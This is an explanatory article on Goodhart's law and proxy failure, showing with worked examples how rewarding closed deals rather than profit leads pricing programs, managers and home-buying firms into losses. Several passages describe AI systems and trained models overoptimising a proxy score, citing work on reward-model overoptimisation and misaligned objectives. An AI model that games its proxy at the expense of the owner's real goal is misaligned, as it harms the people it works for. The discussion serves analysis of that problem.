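# When automated systems and managers are rewarded for closing deals instead of making profit

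## Closed deals, realised profit and Goodhart's law

A business that wants profit often directs its staff, pricing software or AI agents by a figure it can obtain sooner, such as the number of deals closed. That number can rise while profit falls. Suppose an online shop sells 1,000 pairs of headphones a month at $50 a pair, and each pair costs the shop $40, including delivery and returns. The owner instructs a pricing program to increase the number of sales. The program tries lower prices, sells more with each cut, and settles at $38, where the shop sells 3,000 pairs a month. Sales have tripled, but the shop now loses $6,000 a month instead of making $10,000.

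Profit was the owner's *true objective*, meaning what the organisation actually wants. The number of sales was a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for profit. *Deal flow* here means the number of deals that close in a given period (investors also use the phrase for their supply of opportunities). The *close rate* is the share of offers or negotiations that end in a deal. If a sales team makes 200 offers in a month and buyers accept 50, its deal flow is 50 and its close rate is 25%. If the team makes only 60 offers the next month, all very generous, and buyers accept 45, its close rate triples to 75% but its deal flow falls to 45.

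*Margin* is the profit on one deal, in money or as a share of the price. The headphones at $50 have a margin of $10, or 20%. *Realised profit* is what a deal has earned after all its costs. Any profit figure is a forecast until the lender's borrower has repaid, the dealer's car has sold, or the software supplier's contract has ended.

One identity connects the count to the profit:

total profit = number of deals × average profit per deal

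Total profit is, by definition, the number of sales times the average profit per sale, so the effect of pushing sales up depends on what happens to the average. If it stays at $10, then 10% more sales bring 10% more profit, and the owner loses nothing by watching sales alone. If it falls, total profit still rises as long as the number of sales grows by a larger factor than the average shrinks. At a price of $48, with 1,300 sales, the headphone shop earns 1,300 × $8 = $10,400, slightly more than before. At $45, with 1,600 sales, it earns 1,600 × $5 = $8,000. Sales rise after both price cuts, so someone looking only at sales couldn't tell which cut to reverse. Even when the average is steady, it must also be positive for more sales to bring more profit, since a shop that loses $2 on every pair loses more the more it sells.

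### Why organisations count deals anyway

A firm knows by the end of each day how many contracts its customers signed. Counting them costs almost nothing because the firm has to record signatures and payments anyway. It can also credit each deal to one salesperson or one model, which helps it pay commissions or decide which of two pricing programs to keep. Realised profit is slower and more expensive to measure, and harder to attribute. The profit on a used car depends on the buyer who picked it, the workshop that repaired it, the person who sold it and how car prices moved in between, and there is no obvious way to divide the credit.

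The delay matters most for software that learns from results. A program that adjusts prices daily can learn from sales every night, but if profit takes 90 days to come in, it makes 90 adjustments before it receives the first profit figure.

*Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* traces the use of proxies to the same constraints of time and money. A measure that decides an ongoing competition cannot include the long-term outcome, because that outcome has not happened yet. Scientific journals, for example, would like to know whether a study can be replicated before they accept it, but that information does not exist yet. Similarly, a sales director who must settle this quarter's bonuses cannot know how loans that mature in five years will turn out.

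Another, less respectable reason is that people measure whatever they have data on, and closed deals are already in the sales database. *Building less-flawed metrics* gives the example of the h-index, a score of a scientist's citation record. The data available from one citation database heavily influenced its design.

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophical paper on when simplified measures do harm, compares the cost of finding and pursuing the true objective with the value an organisation loses by pursuing the proxy instead. Pursuing the true objective makes sense only if it costs no more than that loss. Among the prices above, the best one earned the headphone shop $10,400 a month and the one that maximised sales lost $6,000. The difference is $16,400 a month, so any system for tracking margins that costs less than that would pay for itself.

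### Goodhart's law

The best-known statement of the problem comes from central banking. In the late 1960s the economist Charles Goodhart joined the Bank of England, where his research with colleagues suggested a fairly stable relationship between the stock of money, incomes and interest rates. This finding was one of the Bank's arguments for lifting its direct controls on bank lending in 1971. In *Problems of Monetary Management*, Goodhart (1984) called what followed "troublesome and at times unhappy". In 1972 and 1973 broad money, a measure that includes interest-bearing bank deposits, grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain.

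Goodhart attributed much of the growth to the change of system itself, though critics blamed lax policy. Banks were now free to compete for market share, and they paid so much interest on large deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by redepositing their loans. That added to the measured stock of money without a matching rise in the incomes that the measure had previously tracked. Goodhart noticed similar breakdowns in other developed countries, almost always worst for whichever measure of money the central bank had chosen as its main indicator.

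Goodhart's law began as a joke in a footnote to a paper that Goodhart wrote for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the proceedings, lists that paper as the first reference to the law. As Goodhart (2006) later worded it, "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it for purposes of control.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell meanwhile reached a similar conclusion about social programmes. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, note that he arguably reached it first. Campbell's law holds that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator for its decisions, the more pressure people will feel to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it was meant to monitor. One of his examples closely resembles counting deals. An employment office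 that rated its staff by the number of cases they handled got quick, ineffective interviews. Rating them by the number of people they placed in jobs led them to concentrate on the easiest applicants and neglect those who most needed help.

The sentence most people now quote came later than either, in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern was building on a formulation by Keith Hoskin. Her wording is tidier than Goodhart's and also stronger, because it omits "tend to".

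These versions do not all make the same claim. Manheim and Garrabrant sort the failures into four types by mechanism. They define a Goodhart effect as the collapse of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy when someone optimises. This can happen without harming the goal. If salespeople split each contract in two, the deal count doubles and is no longer a useful guide to profit, but profit does not change. *Proxy failure* is the more serious case, in which increasing the proxy eventually reduces the true objective. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), a paper on the limits of optimisation in AI, makes the same distinction between cases where further optimisation is useless and cases where it is harmful.

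Even if deals and profit have been correlated in the past, the policy that closes the most deals may not earn the most profit. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) correctly adds that not every proxy is harmful and that stronger optimisation does not always make results worse. Whether optimising a proxy does harm depends on the measure, the choices open to whoever is optimising, and the setting.

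The starting point also matters, as a small model in Neth's paper shows. In the model, happiness and beauty are equally valuable, and limited resources force a trade-off between them. Someone who can measure only happiness maximises it, and ends up with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. The total has fallen if the world began with three units of each (6 in total), but risen slightly if it began with two of each (4 in total). In both cases, a better outcome of roughly 3.3 units of each was available. Likewise, a badly run shop could gain from chasing sales for a while and still earn far less than it could have.

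### Who does the optimising

Goodhart's banks and Campbell's employment officers were people responding to incentives, but the same pattern can occur without people. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, point out that researchers in economics, machine learning, ecology and other fields have described similar patterns under different names. In a business, the optimiser may be a manager who approves discounts or a sales team that decides which customers to call and what to concede.

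It may also be a trained model, meaning software whose internal settings come from an automatic search for a high score on past examples. *Take Goodhart Seriously* identifies two separate gaps: the score is at best a proxy for what the owner wants, and the finished model does not fully optimise even that score. A model trained to predict which offers customers will accept can therefore make wrong predictions, and even its correct predictions can lead to deals that lose money.

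An AI agent that follows written instructions usually runs on a general-purpose language model whose training had nothing to do with the firm's deals. The proxy is in the instruction ("close as many as you can"), so the owner can change it by rewriting a sentence, without retraining a model. Many firms use all of these together. The board wants profit and sets the sales director a revenue target, the director gives the team a quota of deals, and the team configures an agent to raise its close rate. Each figure is a proxy for the one above it, so the agent making the offers is three steps removed from profit.

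These optimisers differ most in *optimisation pressure*, which is how hard and how widely a person or system searches for ways to raise the proxy. A salesperson might try a handful of discounts in a week, while software can test thousands of prices in a day, for every customer at once. According to Neth, proxy failure is especially relevant to AI because developers often train these systems under heavy optimisation pressure, and because a mistake in a widely deployed system does more damage than the same mistake by one person.

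### Telling proxy failure from other losses

A bad proxy can lead a firm to close more deals and make less money, but at least four other causes can produce the same figures, and each calls for a different remedy.

**Bad luck.** Chance has less effect on the average profit per deal as the number of deals grows. Suppose a dealer expects to make $300 on each used car, with a standard deviation of about $2,000. After ten cars, the average could easily miss the forecast by $600, so an average loss of $100 proves little. After 400 cars, the typical miss is $2,000 divided by the square root of 400, or $100. An average loss of $100 is $400 below the forecast, four times the typical miss, so chance is no longer a believable explanation. This assumes that the cars' results are independent. A fall in the whole market affects every car at once and doesn't average out, so the dealer should also compare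 the cars with similar ones bought before the push for volume began. If a buyer picks the cars with the highest estimated values and they turn out to be worth less, that isn't bad luck. Manheim and Garrabrant explain that selecting on a noisy measure also selects for the noise, which makes the shortfall predictable.

**An honest forecasting error.** Redoing the arithmetic with the firm's forecast at the time shows whether a loss came from an honest error. A company buys a house for $195,000, expecting $10,000 of costs and a resale price of $210,000, but sells it for $198,000. It loses $7,000, but it would have made $5,000 if the forecast had been right, so the company was aiming for profit and the forecast was wrong. If it had paid $203,000, it would have lost $3,000 even with a perfect forecast, so something other than profit must have driven the purchase. The test fails if the people who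 need the deals also supply the forecasts, because they can raise the expected resale price until the purchase looks sound. The firm then has to check whether the forecasts err in one direction and whether the errors grew when the targets did. This problem arises with Zillow Offers, the home-buying business of the American property company Zillow.

Some firms deliberately lose money on early deals to gain market share. A meal-delivery company might lose $15 on each new customer's first order and expect four later orders at a profit of $5 each, which would leave it $5 ahead. If the loss is deliberate, there should be evidence that someone responsible for profit approved it in advance, limited the spending and stated where the later gain would come from. A salesperson who gives a 30% discount on the last day of the quarter to reach a quota has no such evidence. Even with such a plan, if customers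 place only two later orders instead of four, the company loses $5 per customer, and a manager who carries on because the customer count looks good is now pursuing a proxy instead of profit.

**Fraud** is a separate problem from proxy failure. In a pure case of proxy failure, the deals are real and the records are accurate, as when the customer did buy the headphones for $38. An auditor can check for fraud by asking a sample of customers whether they agreed to the deals on the terms in the file. If a salesperson has entered orders that nobody placed, the count of deals is false, and better margins on the genuine orders would not correct it. The two problems often have the same cause, because a quota that tempts one employee to discount too far may tempt another to invent a sale. Campbell cited research on police forces under pressure to raise the share of crimes they solved. Burglars could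 get lighter sentences by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, and the researcher believed they confessed to some they had not committed.

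## How pursuing more deals turns a profit into a loss

A firm can usually close more deals by charging less when it sells or offering more when it buys. The first few extra deals cost it very little, but someone who watches only the deal count has no reason to stop there. A firm that can only estimate the value of what it buys has a further problem, because the sellers who accept its offers tend to be the ones it has offered too much.

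### Cutting the price

A shop buys desk lamps for $40 each and sells them to everybody at one price. Each side has a *reservation price*, the worst price it could accept without being worse off than if there were no deal. The shop's is $40. The buyers' reservation prices are spread evenly from $0 to $100, so at a price of $70 the shop sells to the 30% of buyers who would pay more than that. The gap between the buyer's and the seller's reservation prices is the *surplus*, which the two sides divide when they make a deal. If a buyer would pay up to $75, the surplus is $35. The shop gets $30 of it at a price of $70 but only $5 at $45, and either sale adds one to the deal count.

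At a price p, a fraction (100 − p)/100 of buyers accept, and the shop earns p − 40 on each sale. Its average profit per buyer approached is therefore

profit = (p − 40)(100 − p)/100

Profit per buyer approached is zero at $40, where the shop makes nothing on each lamp, and at $100, where nobody buys. Between those prices it follows a symmetrical parabola, so it peaks halfway, at $70. At that price the shop sells to 30% of the buyers it approaches and makes $30 on each sale, an average of $9 per buyer approached.

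Suppose the owner wants more sales, and adds a reward of b dollars per sale to the score that the pricing program maximises. The program now maximises (p − 40 + b)(100 − p)/100. That is the profit formula for a lamp costing 40 − b, so the highest point moves to halfway between 40 − b and 100:

chosen price = 70 − b/2

The real margin on each lamp is now 30 − b/2, and the percentage of buyers who accept is 30 + b/2. Multiplying the two gives the real profit per buyer approached:

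profit = (30 − b/2)(30 + b/2)/100 = 9 − b²/400

| Reward per sale | Price | Buyers who accept | Profit per sale | Profit per buyer approached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $70 | 30% | $30 | $9.00 |
| $10 | $65 | 35% | $25 | $8.75 |
| $20 | $60 | 40% | $20 | $8.00 |
| $40 | $50 | 50% | $10 | $5.00 |
| $60 | $40 | 60% | $0 | $0.00 |
| $80 | $30 | 70% | −$10 | −$7.00 |

When the reward exceeds $60, the shop sells below cost. A price floor at $40 would prevent this, but profit could still fall to zero. A program that is rewarded only for sales cuts the price to zero, so the shop gives a lamp to every buyer and loses $40 on each one.

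The reward in the table is only a number in the program's score. If the shop paid a salesperson the $20 reward in cash, that would cost another $8 per buyer approached (40% of $20) and use up all the remaining profit.

### Marginal and average deals

A *marginal deal* is one that closes only because the firm loosened its terms. When the shop cuts its price from $70 to $60, it closes ten marginal deals for every 100 potential buyers, on top of the 30 deals that would have closed anyway. The ten marginal deals earn $20 each, adding $200, but the other 30 buyers now pay $10 less each, which costs the shop $300. Total profit falls from $900 to $800.

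The average profit per lamp doesn't show this. At $60, the shop still makes $20 on each of the 40 lamps it sells per 100 buyers, for a total of $800. To sell one more, it has to cut the price to $59 for all of them, and 41 lamps at a $19 margin earn $779. The extra sale therefore reduces profit by $21, though a manager looking at the average might reasonably expect it to add about $20.

The same comparison explains why a small reward looks harmless and a large one is ruinous. Near the best price, an extra sale changes total profit very little. At $69 the shop sells 31 lamps and makes $899, only $1 less than before. Each further sale costs about $2 more than the last, and the program keeps cutting the price until the next sale would cost about as much as the reward is worth. A reward of b dollars therefore adds b/2 sales per 100 buyers, at an average cost of b/2 dollars each. Doubling the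 reward doubles both the number of extra sales and their average cost, so the total cost quadruples.

A $10 reward raises sales by a sixth and lowers profit by less than 3%, or 25 cents per buyer approached. Ordinary monthly variation could easily hide so small a drop, so an owner who tests the idea with this reward might wrongly conclude that rewarding sales is nearly free. An $80 reward costs 64 times as much, $16 per buyer approached, and turns the $9 profit into a $7 loss.

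These figures assume that the shop started at its best price. If it started at $80, where it makes $8 per buyer approached, pushing for more sales would raise profit until the price fell to $70. The figures also assume a straight-line relationship between price and sales. A different relationship would change the break-even reward, but profit would still be nearly flat close to the best price, as any smooth curve is near its top.

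The calculation changes when the firm can quote each buyer a separate price, as a negotiator does. If it offers the $60 price only to buyers who would refuse $70, each extra deal earns $20 without reducing the profit on other deals. Selling to any buyer who will pay more than $40 then adds profit. But a negotiator rarely knows the most a buyer will pay, and one rewarded for closing deals has little reason to find out, since offering everyone the discount is quicker and closes at least as many deals.

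### Buying from people who know more

Suppose a company makes instant cash offers for homes. The errors in its value estimates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5%, so about two-thirds of the estimates are within 5% of the home's true value. To leave room for profit, the company offers 5% less than its estimate. Sellers know what their homes are worth and will accept up to 8% less for a quick and certain sale.

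For a home worth 100, the company's estimate is 100 + e, where e is the error, and its offer is 95 + e. (This treats a percentage of the estimate as a percentage of the true value, which makes little difference here.) The result follows in three steps:

1. The seller accepts if 95 + e is at least 92, which means that e is at least −3. That is 0.6 standard deviations below zero, and a normal distribution has 72.6% of its values above that point. About 73% of sellers accept.
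2. The average error on accepted offers is not zero, because the lowest estimates have dropped out. For a normal distribution it is 5 × φ(0.6)/Φ(0.6), where φ is the height of the bell curve at 0.6 and Φ is the share of it lying below 0.6. This comes to 5 × 0.333/0.726, or about 2.3.
3. The company gains 100 − (95 + e) = 5 − e on each home, which averages 5 − 2.3 = 2.7%.

The company planned to make $15,000 on each home worth $300,000, but it makes about $8,100. It loses the other $6,900 to *adverse selection*, which here means that owners are most likely to accept an offer when it is too generous. The company's estimates are therefore too high on average for the homes it buys, even though they are right on average across all the homes it looks at.

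If the company raises every offer by 7 points to get more deals, it offers 102 + e. Sellers now accept whenever e is at least −10, two standard deviations below zero, so about 98% of them do. The average error on accepted offers falls to 0.3, but the company is paying 2% more than its own estimate and loses about 2.3% per home, or $6,800.

| Offer relative to the estimate | Sellers who accept | Average gain per home bought | Average gain per offer made |
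|---|---|---|---|
| 6.6% below | 61% | 3.4% | 2.1% |
| 5% below | 73% | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| 3% below | 84% | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| 1% below | 92% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Equal | 95% | −0.6% | −0.6% |
| 2% above | 98% | −2.3% | −2.2% |

The most profitable offer is 6.6% below the estimate, and nearly four in ten sellers refuse it.

Most of the loss in the last row comes from overpaying. Selection adds only 0.3 points, because almost everyone accepts and little selection remains. Selection does more damage at lower offers, where it removes profit that the company still expects to make. For example, if the company relied on the 5% discount and raised its offers by 4.5 points, it would expect to keep half a point of profit but would lose about 0.2% on each home.

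The company would also struggle to find the cause of its loss by inspecting its newest deals. Raising offers by 7 points brings in about 25 extra homes per 100 offers, all of which it had undervalued by between 3% and 10%. Even at the higher offers, it gains about 3.5% of their value on these homes, which makes them its most profitable deals. The loss comes from the 73 homes it would have bought anyway, where a gain of 2.7% has become a loss of 4.3%.

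A company can also reduce its profit by keeping its discount and seeking volume in homes that are harder to value. If its valuation error on these homes is 10% instead of 5%, an offer 5% below the estimate attracts 62% of sellers and loses 1.2% per home. If the company makes equal numbers of offers on easy and hard homes, it still gains 0.9% on average across all its purchases, so the business looks profitable as a whole, but it would make more money by buying none of the hard homes. Here the additional deals lose money and the old ones are unaffected, whereas raising offers to everyone added profitable deals but reduced the profit on the old ones. A firm can tell the two cases apart only by comparing its total profit with what it would have earned on the previous terms.

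The model omits repairs, financing, selling costs and fees, so a gain of 2.7% might not be a profit. Real sellers do not know exactly what their homes are worth, and some need a quick sale far more than others, so their acceptance depends less on the company's error than it does in the model. The model also omits inspections, which let a company withdraw from some bad purchases, and competing bidders, who make selection worse.

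The model's most important simplification is that it treats errors as independent from one home to the next. *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?* (2023) points out that buyers and sellers used to set prices by reacting to one another, and that machine pricing replaces this with "a single correlated signal". When a whole market turns, the software can overvalue every home at once. If all the estimates in the model drift 3 points too high, the company buys 88% of the homes instead of 73%, which is a fifth more deals, but its gain per home falls from 2.7% to 0.9%.

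### The winner's curse

In an auction, the same effect is known as the *winner's curse*. The bidder with the most optimistic estimate tends to win, so the winner often pays too much, even if the bidders' estimates are right on average. Bazerman and Samuelson demonstrated this in *I Won the Auction But Don't Want the Prize* by auctioning jars of coins worth $8.00. Thaler (1988) reports that the average winning bid was $10.01, a loss of $2.01, even though the average guess at a jar's value was only $5.13.

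Bidders can correct for the winner's curse if they know how large their errors usually are. *The Winner's Curse and Linkage*, a textbook chapter, gives the amount to subtract from each estimate so that winning estimates are right on average. This is a little over one standard deviation with four bidders and 4.86 standard deviations with a million. A company whose home price estimates are typically off by 5% would need to subtract about 5% when four companies bid, and more to make a profit.

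A buyer can overpay even without a rival bidder. *Try to Avoid the Winner's Curse When Negotiating*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, describes a shopper who names a low price for a rug and feels uneasy when the merchant accepts at once. The quick acceptance suggests that the rug may be worth less than the shopper offered.

In a well-known exercise that Samuelson and Bazerman used in 1985, any offer above $0 loses the bidder money on average. The bidder wants to buy a company whose value under its present owner is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100 a share. Only the owner knows the figure, and the company would be worth 50% more to the bidder. An offer of $60 loses money on average, even though the average company is worth $50 to the owner and $75 to the bidder, because the owner will accept only if the true value is $60 or less. Companies in that range are worth an average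 of $30 to the owner and $45 to the bidder, who therefore loses $15. For any offer p up to $100, a company whose owner accepts is worth an average of p/2 to the owner and 0.75p to the bidder, who loses a quarter of the price.

The bidder does best by offering nothing, even though every sale would create a surplus. A bidder who wanted only to close the deal would offer $100 a share, succeed every time, and lose an average of $25 a share.

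In *The Origin of the Winner's Curse*, Charness and Levin (2007) turned the bidding exercise into a choice problem for one person. Their subjects still overbid, even though they had no opponent to misjudge. The difficulty seems to lie in reasoning in advance about what it will mean if the offer succeeds.

The usual measure of accuracy, the average error across all offers, does not reveal the problem. Suppose the home buyer with the 5% error and the 5% discount later learns the true value of every home on which it made an offer. Its average error is zero, but its estimates were 2.3% too high on the 73% of homes it bought and 6.1% too low on the 27% it didn't. Someone studying the refusals would find that the company had badly undervalued those homes, and might recommend raising all offers by 6 points. The company would then lose 1.4% on every home it bought. It needs to measure its error on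 accepted offers, and to do so again whenever it changes its terms, because the new terms attract a different group of sellers.

### Evidence from instant home buyers

*Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2020) studies the American companies that buy homes this way, often called iBuyers. Its property records cover five markets from 2013 to 2018 and include more than 6,000 purchases and sales by companies such as Opendoor and Offerpad. The companies paid about 3.6% less than other buyers paid for similar homes in the same area and quarter, a discount of roughly $9,000 on an average home. Sellers will evidently accept less money for a quick sale, as the model assumes. The companies resold the homes for about 1.6% more than other sellers got, and their average spread was about 5% before the costs of labour, financing, repairs and taxes.

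The discount does not seem to mean that the companies bought worse homes on average. Buchak and colleagues argue that because the companies rarely renovated and often resold within months, a house with a hidden defect at purchase should still have had it at resale and sold for less, not more.

Their choice of homes helps to explain this. The researchers built a simple pricing formula from sales between 2006 and 2012, before instant buyers existed, and noted which kinds of home it valued badly. From 2013, the companies bought none of the quarter of homes that were hardest to price, and they avoided homes that were slow to sell. Observable features such as size, age and location explained over 80% of the variation in the prices of instant buyers' deals, against 68% for everyone else's. Other people apparently considered things that a formula misses, such as the view or a neighbour's neglected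 house, and sellers know about those too.

Instant buyers tended to earn lower returns on resale when a home was harder to price, while ordinary owners tended to earn higher ones. Adverse selection would produce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove it. Hard-to-price homes also stayed in the companies' inventory longer, and a company may cut the price of an empty house just to stop paying to keep it.

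To separate these causes, Buchak and colleagues built a model of the housing market and fitted it to the data. In the model, instant buyers handle about 5% of sales. If they lose the ability to tell good homes from bad ones, their share falls to just above 1%. Inspecting homes more closely doesn't solve the problem, because it takes time and sellers are paying for speed. Adding ten days before closing, with no gain in accuracy, reduces the share to below 1%.

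In the model, when homes sell in about 30 days through ordinary listings, owners of good homes have little reason to accept a discount. They mostly stop selling to the instant buyer, so about 80% of the few homes it assesses as sound and buys turn out to need repairs. Buchak and colleagues conclude that instant buyers should have bought fewer homes in the fast market of 2021, and that expanding, as Zillow did, was likely to lose money. They added that passage after Zillow had left the business, so it is an explanation rather than a forecast.

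Tomasz Piskorski, one of the study's co-authors, writes for Columbia Business School that a valuation error just above 5% can set off adverse selection and cause an instant buyer's market share to collapse. *iBuyer vs Agent*, by Zhang, Lu and Gui, traces this weakness to instant buyers' reliance on what sellers tell them about the property.

Selection can also work in the buyer's favour. *Intermediaries in Decentralized Markets*, a study of used-car sales, found that dealers earn higher prices partly because they acquire better cars than private sellers offer. Cars are more alike than houses and easier to value, so a dealer has a better chance of recognising a bad one and turning it down. A dealer who had to buy a fixed number of cars each week would be less free to refuse bad ones.

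### Can more volume make up for worse terms?

Businesses have a serious argument for pursuing volume. More deals spread fixed costs more thinly, may reduce the cost of each unit, and give the firm more experience to learn from, so a deal that looks poor by itself may still be worth making.

Fixed costs are the simplest case in which more deals raise profit. Suppose the home buyer has overheads of $40 million a year and makes 6,800 offers on $300,000 homes. It offers 5% below its estimates, buys about 4,900 homes, gains $8,100 on each, and breaks even. If it enters another city and buys more homes on the same terms, each one adds $8,100 and the company becomes profitable. The deal count is a good guide to profit here because the terms have not changed.

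If the company instead raises its offers to 3% below the estimate, it buys about 5,700 homes from the same 6,800 offers. Overheads per home fall by $1,100, from $8,100 to $7,000. But the gain per home before overheads falls by $3,400, to $4,700, so the company loses about $13 million.

If each deal loses money before overheads, making more deals increases the total loss, even though a common measure, the loss per deal, improves. When the company offers 2% above its estimates, it loses $6,800 on each home before overheads. Including the $40 million in overheads, it loses about $85 million in total, or $12,800 per home. If it doubles the number of offers, the loss per home drops to $9,800 because more homes share the overheads, but the total loss grows to $131 million.

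Opendoor, the largest instant buyer in Buchak and colleagues' data, made buying more homes the first of three management objectives in its *Q3 2025 Open House* (2025). It argued that higher volume spreads costs and that a large share of a local market attracts both buyers and sellers. The company posted a count of its purchase contracts online and reported an increase from 120 a week in mid-September to 230 in late October. Its other two objectives were to improve profit per home while reselling faster, and to keep fixed costs level as volume grows.

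Its accounts show why the second objective matters. In the second quarter of 2025 it sold 4,299 homes, which contributed about $16,000 each towards overheads and interest, and made a net loss of $29 million. In the third quarter it sold 2,568 homes, which contributed about $7,800 each, and lost $90 million. The contributions were positive, so more sales on the same terms would have reduced the loss. But to eliminate the third-quarter loss through volume alone, it would have had to sell about 11,600 more homes contributing $7,800 each, or 5,600 contributing $16,000 each, before counting interest on the extra homes.

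StockStory's *Opendoor (NASDAQ:OPEN) Reports Sales Below Analyst Estimates In Q2 CY2026 Earnings* (2026) reported an operating loss of about 16% of revenue for the second quarter of 2026, when Opendoor sold 1,960 fewer homes than a year earlier. However, the company aimed to break even over the twelve months after the end of 2026. Piskorski notes the persistent losses at both Zillow and Opendoor, but adds that Amazon also took a long time to become reliably profitable.

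Selling more can also lower the cost of each unit, for instance through bulk discounts. The lamp shop earns $8 per buyer approached at a price of $60, down from $9 at $70. If the extra sales let it buy lamps for $37.50 instead of $40, it earns $9 again. To earn $9 at a price of $40, it would need to buy them for $25. A small saving can justify a small price cut, but the saving needed grows quickly as the price falls.

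Some benefits arrive later, such as repeat orders or useful data. If each lamp sale brings v dollars of future benefit that the profit figure omits, it makes sense to correct for this with a reward per sale, ideally of exactly v dollars. Any other reward b leaves the shop worse off by (b − v)²/400 dollars per buyer approached. With a future benefit of $10 per sale, a $10 reward is ideal, a $20 reward is no better than none, and a $60 reward leaves the shop $6.25 per buyer worse off than the ideal. A firm that defends its deal count by pointing to future benefits therefore needs to estimate their value per deal, because they don't justify a reward larger than that.

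Learning to value homes more accurately can be worth a great deal to the home-buying company. If experience reduces its valuation error from 5% to 3%, then with offers 5% below its estimates it buys 84% of the homes instead of 73% and gains 4.1% on each instead of 2.7%. That adds about $4,600 for every later offer on a $300,000 home. If the company gets this experience by making 500 offers at 2% above its estimates, it ends up about $6.3 million worse off than with its usual offers, and needs about 1,400 further offers to recover the money. The experiment is expensive because about three-quarters of the homes it buys would have been available at the usual lower price.

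The company recovers the money only if it goes back to its old discount. If it kept offering 2% above its estimate, it would pay $306,000 for a home worth $300,000 even after learning to value every home perfectly, and every seller would accept.

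## How proxies fail as they are pushed harder

The lamp shop lost money by cutting its price, and the home buyer lost money partly because sellers accepted its most mistaken offers. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four types of failure: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Several often occur together, but they have different causes, and extra pressure worsens some much more than others.

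### Four ways to lose the link between deals and profit

*Regressional* failure is the predictable shortfall that comes from selecting on a noisy measure. Suppose a retail chain finds that deals and profit follow a joint normal distribution across its branches, with a correlation of 0.5. For a branch two standard deviations above average on deals,

expected profit = 0.5 × 2 = 1 standard deviation above average

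Suppose the average branch closes 100 deals and earns $100,000 in profit, with standard deviations of 20 deals and $20,000, and the correlation between deals and profit is 0.5. A branch that closes 140 deals should then earn about $120,000, not $140,000. About one in eight such branches will earn less than the average branch.

This is disappointing but not harmful, since a branch with 160 deals should still earn more, about $130,000. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that when the goal and the error are independent and normally distributed, the expected value of the goal always rises with the proxy. Regressional failure therefore cannot explain why profit would fall. Manheim and Garrabrant consider it unavoidable with any inexact measure, but *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they act on, calls it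 the easiest type to beat because ordinary statistics can correct for it. The chain can make this correction by halving each branch's lead.

The correction depends on large errors being rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if they are common enough compared with large values of the goal, the goal and the proxy become negatively correlated among the top scores. Suppose a few branches sign up 5,000 people for a free trial and record each one as a deal. Those branches fill the top of the table, and head office learns almost nothing about profit from them. *Take Goodhart Seriously* bases its distinction between useless and harmful optimisation on how common such extreme errors are.

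*Extremal* failure occurs when optimisation pushes a proxy beyond the range in which its relationship to the goal was observed. Suppose the lamp shop has only ever charged between $80 and $90. At $90 it sells 10 lamps per 100 buyers and makes a profit of $500, and at $80 it sells 20 and makes $800, so each extra lamp seems to add $30. A program that extrapolates from this predicts a profit of $2,000 from selling 60 lamps. But to sell 60 lamps the shop must charge $40, which leaves no profit.

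The program's formula was too simple, but even a correct formula can stop applying at a threshold. An installation firm might earn $400 on each of the first 50 jobs in a month, which its own crews can do, and lose $100 on every job after that because it has to hire subcontractors. No amount of data from months with 50 or fewer jobs would reveal this. *Embedded Agency* describes extremal failure as harder to anticipate than regressional failure because the change is so sharp.

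In *causal* failure, the firm's intervention breaks the link between deals and profit. Salespeople who know their customers well may close more deals and also earn more on each, so the two figures rise together. If a manager then lets everyone approve their own discounts, deals increase but nobody knows the customers any better. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this can happen even to someone who understands the system perfectly. Their example is a planner who puts many windmills in a windy place and slows the wind.

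*Adversarial* failure involves other people pursuing their own aims. According to a story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. A salesperson who earns a fee per contract can similarly create extra deals by persuading customers to cancel and sign again. Customers can also exploit a quota by waiting for end-of-quarter discounts.

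The home-buying company's adverse selection also belongs here, because sellers decide which offers to accept using knowledge the company lacks. The winner's curse among equally ignorant bidders is regressional, so bidders can correct for it. If the company makes any correction, though, sellers may respond by changing which homes they bring to it.

### Objectives that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a machine that works for a person who values several attributes of the world and wants more of each. The machine's score covers only some of these attributes. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the machine can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute has a lowest possible value.

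They prove that if the machine's search settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the score ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the machine could lower a missing attribute further and use the freed resources to raise its score, so the search would not have finished.

The lamp shop fits this model closely. If it sells n lamps per 100 buyers at a margin of m dollars each, then

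n + m = 60

Each extra sale lowers the margin on every lamp by a dollar, so a program that scores only n will push m as low as the shop allows. The shop breaks one assumption, because more sales hurt it when the margin is negative. But Neth explains that this theorem only requires the score to increase with the attributes it covers.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that if an attribute missing from the proxy can fall far enough, the person's true utility eventually drops below any given level. This result assumes compactness, which means, roughly, that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. In their example, the designers of a content recommendation system value advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. Whichever two of the four the system optimised, total utility eventually fell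 below its starting level.

Neth objects that the theorem shows only that optimisation would be very harmful if the lower bounds were low enough, and they may not be. Neth also objects that the compactness condition excludes every objective with a limit to how bad things can get. Shareholders in a limited company, for example, can lose only what they invested, so the condition excludes their financial interest, even though chasing deals could bankrupt the company.

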